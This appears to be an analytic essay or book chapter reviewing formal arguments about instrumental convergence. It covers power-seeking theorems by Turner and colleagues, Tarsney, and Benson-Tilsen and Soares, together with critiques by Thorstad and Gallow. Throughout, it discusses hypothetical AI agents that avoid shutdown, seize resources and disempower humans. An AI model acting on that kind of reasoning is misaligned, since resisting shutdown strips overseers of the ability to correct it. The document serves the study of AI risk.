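Several readers rejected Gallow's independence condition because an agent who loves a world with a million paperclips presumably doesn't hate the world with a million and one. One of them suggested drawing Sia's desires from a Gaussian process, which generates random functions whose values at nearby points can be similar.

Proposition 3 still holds after this change as long as flipped desires remain as likely as the originals, because the flipping argument doesn't require desires to be independent. But the guarantee in Proposition 5 can fail. Suppose Sia is choosing between a small, medium and large amount of something. If she wants either as much as possible or as little as possible, the medium amount is never her first choice, whereas with independent desires it would have at least a 25 per cent chance of being her first choice.

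Dropping independence therefore helps the defender, since resources and technology usually let an agent reach a more varied range of worlds. But it also requires assuming that Sia groups worlds roughly as we do, caring about how much matter she has rearranged but little about exactly when she did it. That assumption is plausible for any agent that people would build, but it is harder to defend for someone who also insists that Sia's desires could be too alien to describe in English.

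Another reader agreed with Gallow's conclusion but thought he should have attacked the idea of a randomly selected goal. This reader argued that any measure over goals is arbitrary except the one that training produces, and that it is far from obvious that training tends to produce dangerous goals. This is close to the charge of diagnostic dilution, because drawing Sia's desires at random ignores what we know about how developers made her. Gallow has a good defence, since he adopted random desires to be charitable to the thesis. Defenders of the thesis who give up random draws need evidence about the goals that training produces.

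*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on a distribution over goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to a system whatever its goals, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. Gallow's objections to particular distributions therefore don't apply. But the paper concedes to him that knowing the direction of an incentive without its magnitude isn't enough to predict what a system will do. For Russell's coffee robot, this would be like knowing that a human might switch it off, but not whether the chance is large enough to outweigh the disadvantage of pressing the button.

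## Power-seeking theorems and the objection to counting goals

Gallow's bias towards having more choices later resembles a result in machine learning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means staying switched on. They reassigned the rewards an agent might get among the possible outcomes in every way, then counted how many of these assignments favour each action. Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the count can predict what a system built by people would do.

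### Rewards, discounting and power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. It has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes one action and collects the reward of its current state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and following an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible.

The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when it comes one step later and 8.1 when it comes two steps later. As γ approaches 1, the agent's long-run average reward comes to outweigh everything else.

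Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by averaging over goals, as in the example of the novelist, the racing driver and the monk. Their full definition is:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step. If the agent received a reward of r on every step after this one, the discounted total would be γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which is γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r.

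Their main example is a small environment with two rooms. At the start, the agent can go through the left doorway or the right one, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has two states beyond its doorway, and the agent can't come back out. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it has to go straight back down.

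Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two rewards averages 2/3. The average for the left-hand room is between these, because the agent can be in the upper state only on every other step.

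| Where the agent is | Power when γ = 0.5 | Power as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower state of the left-hand room | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Either state of the right-hand room | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only goal the agent could have was to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power.

### The two theorems

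Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing one probability distribution over goals, so they defined "most" in terms of permutations. A permutation is one way of assigning a given set of rewards to the states. For example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to three states in six ways. One action is better than another for most reward functions if, for every set of rewards, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second. A tie is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary English.

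They proved two theorems that hold at every discount rate:

- *States with more options have more power.* If everything the agent could do from state B has a counterpart among the things it could do from state A, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions.
- *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, which the agent can't reach in any other way. If everything it could do after the second action has a counterpart after the first, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, for most reward functions.

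The two rooms show how the proof works. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it can also settle in the upper state. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart makes going right better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

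Shutdown needs a separate result, which Turner and colleagues proved only for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, whether that is standing idle in the middle of a room or being shut down. An idle robot can still move, so it could pass through the middle of the room on its way to somewhere better. Shutdown is permanent, so an agent that would rather end up elsewhere has to avoid it.

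Thorstad summarises the theorems as if they covered shutdown at any discount rate, saying that going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down. This doesn't follow, because an agent that goes left must first spend a step in the doorway. Suppose seven of the eight states are worth 1 and the other is worth 0. For any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is better than going left if the 0 is on the left doorway or the lower state of the left-hand room, and going left is better only if the 0 is on shutdown. The two options are equally good in the other five cases, so shutting down is better in twice as many cases as going left. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he left out the long-run result to keep the mathematics simple, and his objections don't depend on this mistake.

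If we ignore the loop in the left-hand room, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can end up in one of four places: shutdown, the lower state on the left, or either state on the right. Four different rewards can be assigned to these places in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and the agent does better by staying active in the other 18, or 75 per cent. Including the loop increases this share only slightly, to about 76.5 per cent if the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

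In larger environments the majority can be much bigger. In the game Pac-Man, going left into a ghost might lead to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of endings. Some consequences of this reasoning are reassuring. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, since breaking it would reduce the agent's options.

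Although power is defined as an average of how well the agent can do, these theorems aren't true by definition, because they also depend on the structure of the environment. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power usually isn't optimal. An agent can go north, where it can choose from three possible endings, or north-east, where it can choose from only two of the same three. Going north gives it more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is a detour unless the agent wants the third ending. If the agent's rewards are drawn at random, going north is optimal only one time in three. The theorems require the environment's structure to be quite regular, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the matching options required by their two general theorems are hard to find in practice.

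### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if agents tend to avoid shutdown, this isn't evidence for the catastrophic claim. He thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument. If someone says we could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower humanity, one can reply that the system would resist. But this reply assumes that the system is already trying to disempower humanity.

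Turner and colleagues suggest a connection between the two, conjecturing that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to defend this conjecture. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can and stop humans from interfering. He replies with Gallow's point that a world without humans might offer an agent fewer options. Even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a person can keep their options open by renting a flat instead of buying one, without making anyone worse off.

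The second defence is that the theorems show that agents seek power because they are explicitly about power. But power here means being in a good position to achieve goals, and an agent could seek that in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Levinstein and Rushing likewise found that being well placed to reach a goal differs from controlling resources that matter to people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this difference too, saying they don't yet understand formally if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others.

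Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim, but shutdown avoidance matters more than his argument suggests. As Russell's coffee robot shows, a system can be dangerous to people who try to switch it off even if it doesn't want power over them. If developers rely on an off-switch to correct their mistakes, a general tendency to resist it would make those mistakes harder to correct, whatever the system wanted. How much harm that would cause depends on what the system would do to people to avoid being switched off, which the two-room model can't show because it has no people in it.

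### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad accepts the theorems and uses them to make an agent harmless. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states. The agent still has three active endings outside it, so there are twelve places where it could settle. If they all have different rewards, the highest reward is equally likely to be on any of them, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward enters Dreamland in 9/12, or 75 per cent, of permutations. With 1,000 states, the figure is 1,000/1,003, or about 99.7 per cent. The reasoning that was supposed to show that most agents avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most agents will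 enter Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a choice. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy technical fix. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, because counting sheep is much the same as counting goats, they give up the assumption that the original count depended on. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

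The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the agent values all nine Dreamland states equally, they behave like a single ending. The agent then has four different values to compare, and it enters Dreamland in only 25 per cent of permutations, just as with the original shutdown state. The probability falls from 75 to 25 per cent, although the environment is unchanged, because we no longer treat the nine states as separate things to want.

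A defender can reasonably say that the active endings differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the Dreamland states differ in ways that matter to hardly any. The differences between sheep would not matter to a system that wants to build houses or cure diseases. This seems a good answer, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are realistic. The defender then has to justify that judgement, because counting states is no longer enough. Gallow's readers ran into the same problem when they suggested that an agent should value similar worlds similarly.

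Dreamland also might not be an easy fix in practice. To win the count, it has to offer more endings than everything the agent could do outside. That is easy in a model with two rooms, but a real computer is part of the world, and the world outside it can be arranged in far more ways than its memory can. An agent that strongly preferred one Dreamland state might also want to protect the computer running Dreamland. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where nobody can shut Dreamland down.

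### Permuted values and trained agents

Thorstad also asks why anyone should care about permutations of an agent's values, since an agent acts on the values it has. In his example, an agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each state in the left-hand room, 1 to each state in the right-hand room and 0 to everything else, so it will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand states, we get an agent that will go right instead, but it is a different agent.

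Thorstad thinks the most natural interpretation is that the agent was lucky. On this reading, if its designers had trained it slightly differently, it could easily have had one of the other permutations, most of which favour staying active. Thorstad replies that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values gives someone who enjoys robbery and thinks helping old ladies is terrible. He doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way, even with different genes and a different upbringing.

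The contrast is clearer if Thorstad could also blackmail the lady (−150) or murder her (−500). There are now four options, and one of the crimes has the highest value in three-quarters of the permutations. This is the same 75 per cent as before, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad has a 75 per cent chance of being a criminal. His values developed together, in a way that made him dislike all three crimes for similar reasons.

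The comparison is a convincing objection to treating permutations as equally likely. Turner and colleagues anticipate it. They say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. But they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some permutations may be more likely than others. They suggest that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. If so, the argument depends on how hard it is to specify goals, which the theorems alone can't establish.

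Thorstad's own case also depends on an assumption about training. He argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data and moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right about what the system would conclude, but it might not act on that conclusion, and the same problem applies to his earlier example of the chatbot that refused to give people tumours. He describes the system as if it were a well-brought-up person, but developers don't know how closely training resembles a good upbringing.

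Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the theory. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it has the choice in a new situation.

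This is an improvement because it no longer counts goals that training has ruled out. Suppose training fixes the rewards of 100 familiar states, and the agent then faces four new states whose rewards training has left open: shutdown and three ways of carrying on. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any permutation of these four rewards, the chance that the highest is for carrying on is again 75 per cent, however well the agent behaved in training.

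But Thorstad's objection applies to the four new states in the same way. He had presumably never considered blackmailing that particular lady before, but his experience still gave him some idea of how much he would dislike it. Neural networks also carry over what they have learned to new cases, often well and sometimes badly. An agent that had learned to stop whenever people asked might treat the new shutdown state as another example of stopping. Its rewards for the four states would then be far from interchangeable. So besides knowing that several goals are compatible with training, we need to know which of them training is likely to produce.

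### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses another weakness of the original theorems, which applied only to optimal policies. It replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure takes an adjustable setting as input, such as a list of utilities. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes it choose from the first set, some permutation of that setting makes it choose from the second.

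In Turner and Tadepalli's version of Pac-Man, there are three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of these settings and a fruit is best in the other four, so there are two distinct settings that lead to fruit for each one that leads to death. They prove that, in general, if each setting that favours one set of outcomes can be turned into n distinct settings that favour another set, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set. This theorem also gives the three-to-one majorities in the two-room and Dreamland examples.

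The result covers some very unimpressive decision-makers:

- One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to fruit.
- Another ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random. It counts as retargetable too, since it always has a two-thirds chance of getting fruit.
- A third always chooses death, whatever its setting. It is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

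This shows that the tendency doesn't depend on perfect rationality, which critics often complained that the earlier theorems assumed. It also shows that an agent can count as "seeking power" here without trying to do anything. The random agent usually survives because there are more ways to survive than to die.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI systems because rewards are so rare. They distinguish the training process, which may be retargetable, from the agent it produces, which may seek power. They argue that as training methods improve, developers will be able to get agents to do a wider range of things by changing the reward. They conclude that these methods will be more retargetable and that the agents will have stronger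 tendencies to seek power. They describe it as speculation that such agents would take power from humans.

The argument has some force, because people want general-purpose systems that they can direct towards many tasks. But a system that can be redirected need not be redirected at random. The formal definition of retargeting with n permutations requires every permuted setting to be one of the settings under consideration. If we consider only the rewards that a sensible developer would use, many permuted settings fall outside that set, and the theorem may no longer apply. For example, a developer might train a system to write software in any of a hundred programming languages without ever using a reward function that makes deleting the company's files the best outcome.

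In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli also acknowledge the point Ngo had pressed Turner on, that a trained system may not pursue the reward its developers used to train it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, therefore limits the prediction substantially, applying it to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

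### Counting plans instead of goals

The retargetability theorem helps explain why Turner now thinks that convergence depends on how an AI system makes decisions. The agent that always chooses death is in the same environment as the one that maximises utility, but only the second tends to survive, so the environment can't explain the difference. His theorems identify some decision procedures that produce convergence, including maximising and satisficing (accepting any option that is good enough).

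The same goes for Bensinger's claim that most plans for achieving a hard enough goal are deadly. He counts plans instead of goals, so objections to permuting an agent's values don't apply to his claim, but which plan a system picks still depends on the system. Suppose the most reliable plan for building a brain emulation has a 90 per cent chance of success and is deadly, while the best safe plan has a 70 per cent chance. That difference is a fact about the world, but a system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose the deadly one, while a system that refuses to kill people will choose the safe one. Having a thousand deadly plans for every safe one would make the safe plan harder to find, but it wouldn't change which of the two each system preferred.

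One online critic objected that Turner was using "psychology" to mean only a probability distribution over policies. If we say that a system never takes an unsafe action, we rule out some policies without explaining how the system avoids them. This is a fair complaint, since describing a system that refuses to kill people is much easier than building one. But Turner doesn't claim that building one is easy, and he allows for a weaker version of Bensinger's view, in which training a system hard for success would by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many such plans.

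That version seems the most promising, because evidence could support or undermine its claim about training and because it explains why the number of dangerous plans might matter. If dangerous plans are much more common than safe ones, a system searching for anything that works will probably find a dangerous one first. Commercial pressure could make this worse, because customers may prefer the system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Whether developers' penalties for harmful behaviour would outweigh all this again depends on training.

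### A model with regions and resources

In an older paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent with a particular utility function instead of counting goals or plans. They work out when the agent will take resources from a part of the universe it doesn't care about. They assume that the agent picks the best available strategy, which meets Turner's demand to specify how the agent decides.

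In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and decides how to divide its resources among them. What it does in one region can affect another only by changing the resources it has available. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of all the regions. (Thorstad's summary adds up these values over time as well, but the original model counts only the final state.)

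The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some more. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but eventually pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

1. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies, then at least one of its best strategies takes resources from the region.
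2. If those resources would allow it to do better elsewhere than it could without them, then all of its best strategies take resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

In the third case, let u be the most the agent could achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, and let Δ be the difference between the best and worst states of the region, by the agent's own standard. The agent takes resources from the region if it can use them to achieve more than u + Δ elsewhere.

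The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. The proofs are also weaker than they may sound, because an agent counts as taking resources if it performs at least one action that produces some. Installing a single solar panel on a hillside would qualify. To show that an agent would take all of a region's resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a more specific example called the Bit Universe.

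Each region in the Bit Universe is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently ruins it but yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with each region given a weight. Suppose humans live in a region that reads 0101, the arrangement they prefer, and another region reads 0000. If the agent gives the human region no weight, it burns all four human cells and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111.

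Now suppose the agent gives the human region twice as much weight as the other. It burns cells in the other region to turn the human region into 1111, and uses what is left to make one more 1. It brings resources into the human region, but the humans still lose the pattern they wanted. In general, the agent leaves at most one 0 in any region it cares about and burns or changes the rest.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer people who expect powerful systems to leave us alone. Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that such systems wouldn't need ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take the Earth's resources as well as the more abundant energy elsewhere, so anyone making this argument would have to show that the Earth's resources aren't worth collecting. They consider this implausible, because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million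 joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter store about ten times that amount on average. Others have argued that cooperation and trade are convergent goals. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking what it wants.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds little of this surprising. We already knew that an agent which cares nothing for humans won't treat them well, just as he grinds coffee beans without concern for their welfare. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including those that do care about us. For these agents, the model shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as governments do all the time. The theorems don't establish the more alarming claim that such agents are likely to face a trade-off that disempowers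 humanity and to think it worth making.

He also objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a high weight so that the agent brings resources into it. But as the example of 0101 shows, a high weight protects people only if the agent also values the right things about the place where they live. Thorstad can still say that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume the agent's values will be wrong. They write that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but developers try to prevent this independence.

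Thorstad also complains that the agent is a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple-minded to represent reasons against doing so. He suggests simple repairs. For instance, the agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by the square of that probability. An action worth 100 with a 10 per cent chance of passing would then score 1, while one worth 20 with a 99 per cent chance would score about 19.6. This would work in the model, but the agent might still take the dangerous action if it could gain enough. If the first action had a utility of 10,000, it would score 100 and the agent would choose it. Thorstad's alternative, ignoring any action whose probability falls below a threshold, avoids this problem. Both repairs assume that developers can get a real system to follow such a rule,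 and that it will estimate the probabilities honestly.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list other limits. No real system can literally maximise expected utility. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent self-preservation only crudely. They conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them the right goals. This conclusion is more modest than the catastrophic claim, and it fits what they proved. A powerful maximiser that is indifferent to people will treat them as a source of materials if that is worthwhile, but we need separate evidence that anyone will build one.

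Tarsney concludes that theorems of this kind can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations if they depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment. Two such assumptions are an indifferent agent, which concerns goals, and a pair of matching rooms, which concerns the environment.

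## A decision-theoretic defence of a limited thesis

Tarsney looks for a theorem that assumes less, because the existing power-seeking theorems may depend too heavily on assumptions about rewards or rooms. He isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, so he defends only the premise that power is a convergent instrumental goal. His paper is probably the strongest formal answer to the critics so far, although he also proves that this premise is often not enough to predict what an agent will do.

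### Decision trees and the random agent

Tarsney represents a series of choices as a decision tree. At a choice node, the agent picks a branch. At a chance node, each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies which branch the agent would pick at each choice node, and it produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome.

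Suppose a student can accept a job now, or first apply for a scholarship and take the job if she fails to win it. Accepting now gives her the job for certain. Applying first gives her a 30 per cent chance of the scholarship and a 70 per cent chance of the job. She can also toss a coin to choose between the two strategies, which gives her a 15 per cent chance of the scholarship and an 85 per cent chance of the job.

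An expected-utility maximiser compares the lotteries still available from each branch and chooses the branch that contains the best one. Each branch is a position the agent could put itself in, so the agent's preferences between branches represent its instrumental goals.

To model ignorance about final goals, Tarsney draws the agent's utilities for the outcomes, which lie between 0 and 1, from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

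- *Symmetric.* Swapping utilities between outcomes always gives an equally likely utility function.
- *Regular.* The distribution doesn't rule out any kind of utility function in advance. Formally, every region of possible utility functions that has some volume has some probability.
- *Almost surely non-uniform.* The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such a system would have no goals.

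He calls a maximiser with utilities of this kind a random agent, and assumes that it breaks ties at random. Turner and colleagues also permuted goals, but their agents add up discounted rewards, whereas a random agent can have any utility function over final outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, because he thinks ignorance doesn't justify that assumption.

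A convergent goal is then a ranking of positions that predicts which of two branches a random agent will take. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked branch as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. The prediction must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Strict convergence is still a weak requirement, since a 50.1 per cent chance would satisfy it.

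### Three notions of power

For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in several ways, of which three matter most:

| Notion of power | The agent has more power in branch X than in branch Y if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X contains every lottery in Y, and at least one more | Strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 1) |
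| Interiority | X contains every lottery in Y, and every slight variation on each of them | Absolutely convergent (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | X contains every lottery in Y, and at least one more, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Only weakly convergent (Proposition 3) |

A small case shows why inclusion gives strict convergence. One branch leads to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose between A and B. If we ignore exact ties between A and B, the agent prefers B half the time and takes the larger branch. The other half of the time it prefers A, which it can get from either branch, so it picks one at random:

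P(larger branch) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%

The general proof has the same two parts. The larger branch can't be worse, because it contains everything in the smaller one. To show that it is sometimes better, Tarsney takes a lottery found only in the larger branch. Since the agent can randomise between strategies, the lotteries in the smaller branch form a convex shape, and a flat surface can separate such a shape from any point outside it. That surface corresponds to a utility function for which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller branch. The same is true for very similar utility functions, and regularity guarantees that this group has some probability. Every other agent either prefers the larger branch or is indifferent, so the total comes to more than 50 per cent.

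Interiority removes the ties. Suppose one branch gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the other starts from the same probabilities but lets the agent move up to 5 percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 from the first branch and 0.55 from the second, because it can move 5 points from C to A. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes can make a similar improvement, so it will take the second branch.

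Permuted inclusion is close to the relation in Turner and colleagues' theorems, where one position contains a copy of the options in another. Its proof relies on symmetry. A set of lotteries and a relabelled copy of it are equally likely to contain the better lottery, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But it may not make it better either. Tarsney gives this example:

- Going up gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
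- Going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Swapping the labels A and B turns the only lottery available above into one of the two available below, so going down gives the agent more power. Yet an agent that prefers A goes up and an agent that prefers B goes down, so the chances of going up and going down are equal. The extra lottery only shifts more probability to B, so it doesn't attract any agent that wasn't already going down. A fourth notion, which combines relabelling with interiority, restores strict convergence.

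### What an agent would pay for power

These results are so simple that Gallow's complaint, that some claims about the usefulness of power are tautologies, could be made about them too. Tarsney replies that his propositions are no more tautological than other mathematical truths. His definitions also don't mention the agent's own goals, unlike the definition Gallow criticised.

His more important reply is that the results affect what an agent will give up for power. Suppose the agent in the last example about interiority can reach the more flexible branch only by running a risk *p* of ending up with C, which it values at 0. It accepts the risk if (1 − *p*) × 0.55 is more than 0.5, which means a risk of up to about 9 per cent. Every agent with non-uniform preferences will accept a small enough risk to gain more power in the sense of interiority. With inclusion, only some agents will give something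 up for more power, and none will do so for less.

However, the 75 per cent chance of taking the branch with A and B drops to just under 50 per cent if taking it lowers the agent's utility by even a tiny amount. An agent that prefers A is then no longer indifferent between the branches and always takes the smaller one. If the utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the chance to about 40 per cent. But if the larger branch contains A and nine other outcomes, the agent accepts the same penalty 80 per cent of the time.

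So how often an agent accepts a loss to gain power depends on how much that power widens its options, which strict convergence doesn't measure. Tarsney leaves such quantities to future research. He remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be worrying enough, and that the most interesting question is what an agent would do when it had little chance of success and a lot to lose.

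If getting power uses up time or puts something at risk, the lost time or added risk is part of what the powerful branch leads to. That branch then no longer contains everything in the other one, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply to the choice. They apply directly only when an agent can gain power without such losses or risks, so they support the usefulness claim better than the pursuit claim.

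### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that his notions of power cover several instrumental goals that other writers have listed separately, such as survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from its doing nothing. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it would have other options too. Survival is therefore better by inclusion, and usually by interiority.

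He admits that this involves some idealisation, which matters because an idle machine isn't quite the same as a destroyed one. Its owners may keep guarding it or try again to switch it off. An agent whose goal is to be switched off by morning can't achieve that by sitting still, although it could if it were able to shut itself down. The argument works best for agents that value their own survival only for what it lets them do.

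The case for information is simpler. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize. An agent that picks a box without looking has a 50 per cent chance of getting the prize. If it can look first, it can make sure of the prize, but it can also ignore what it saw and pick the left-hand box anyway. Looking therefore adds to the lotteries available to the agent without removing any. Tarsney connects this with a theorem, published by I. J. Good in 1966, that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser.

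Tarsney's result is consistent with Gallow's example, in which Sia gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction. The chance branches in Tarsney's decision trees have fixed probabilities, whereas the predictor in Gallow's example has already acted on a forecast of what Sia will later choose.

Money, energy and computing power might help an agent with any goal it could have, which would be an advantage in the sense of interiority. Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous. An agent that burns a forest for energy gains many options but loses every outcome in which the forest is still standing, so neither branch contains the other. He accepts that most choices involve trade-offs like this, and that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank a real agent's options.

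He thinks the results can still be useful approximations, just as Good's theorem is useful even though gathering information always has some drawback. That is fair when the neglected drawback is small, like the effort of opening a box. It is less convincing for an agent that takes resources from people, because the damage it does or the reaction it provokes may matter more to its decision than what it gains.

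### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of every pair of positions can be convergent, even weakly. This rules out a convergent ranking based on a single number for power, which would otherwise be useful. One such number, which Tarsney considers, is the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With three outcomes, it looks like this:

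| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two | Expected utility if it can give one outcome a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We could draw agents from a distribution in which nearly all are easy to please, or from one in which nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions can meet the three conditions if they leave a little probability for every other kind of utility function. A random agent is almost certain to take the first branch under one distribution and the second branch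 under the other, so no single ranking can be correct for both.

The candidate measure scores the first branch at about 0.69 and the second at 0.65. It would therefore give the wrong result for almost every agent in a population that was hard to please.

We may need to know something about the process that produced an agent's goals to predict which branch it will take. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow's results. He thinks the argument from power-seeking needs assumptions about how a system works, how it learns and what it learns from, whereas many writers have thought it needs few substantive assumptions about artificial agents. Tarsney's negative result supports Thorstad's conclusion, even though Tarsney's paper defends the thesis.

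### Agents close to absolute power

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power doesn't have to choose between protection against bad outcomes and a better chance of good ones, because it can bring about the outcome it likes most. No other position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Real agents will rarely have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

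An agent that seeks absolute power might fail to gain it, so, as in Gallow's billionaire example, the attempt has to be better than the alternative. If the agent's favourite outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt 0 and life without power 0.95, it needs a better than 95 per cent chance of success. Tarsney therefore says that absolute power will tempt most maximisers unless their other prospects are very good or the costs of seeking power are very high.

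The prediction therefore depends on the agent's world. It is strongest for an agent like Bostrom's singleton, which has no serious rivals. In a world more like ours, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power can mean giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life". Convergence may then be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

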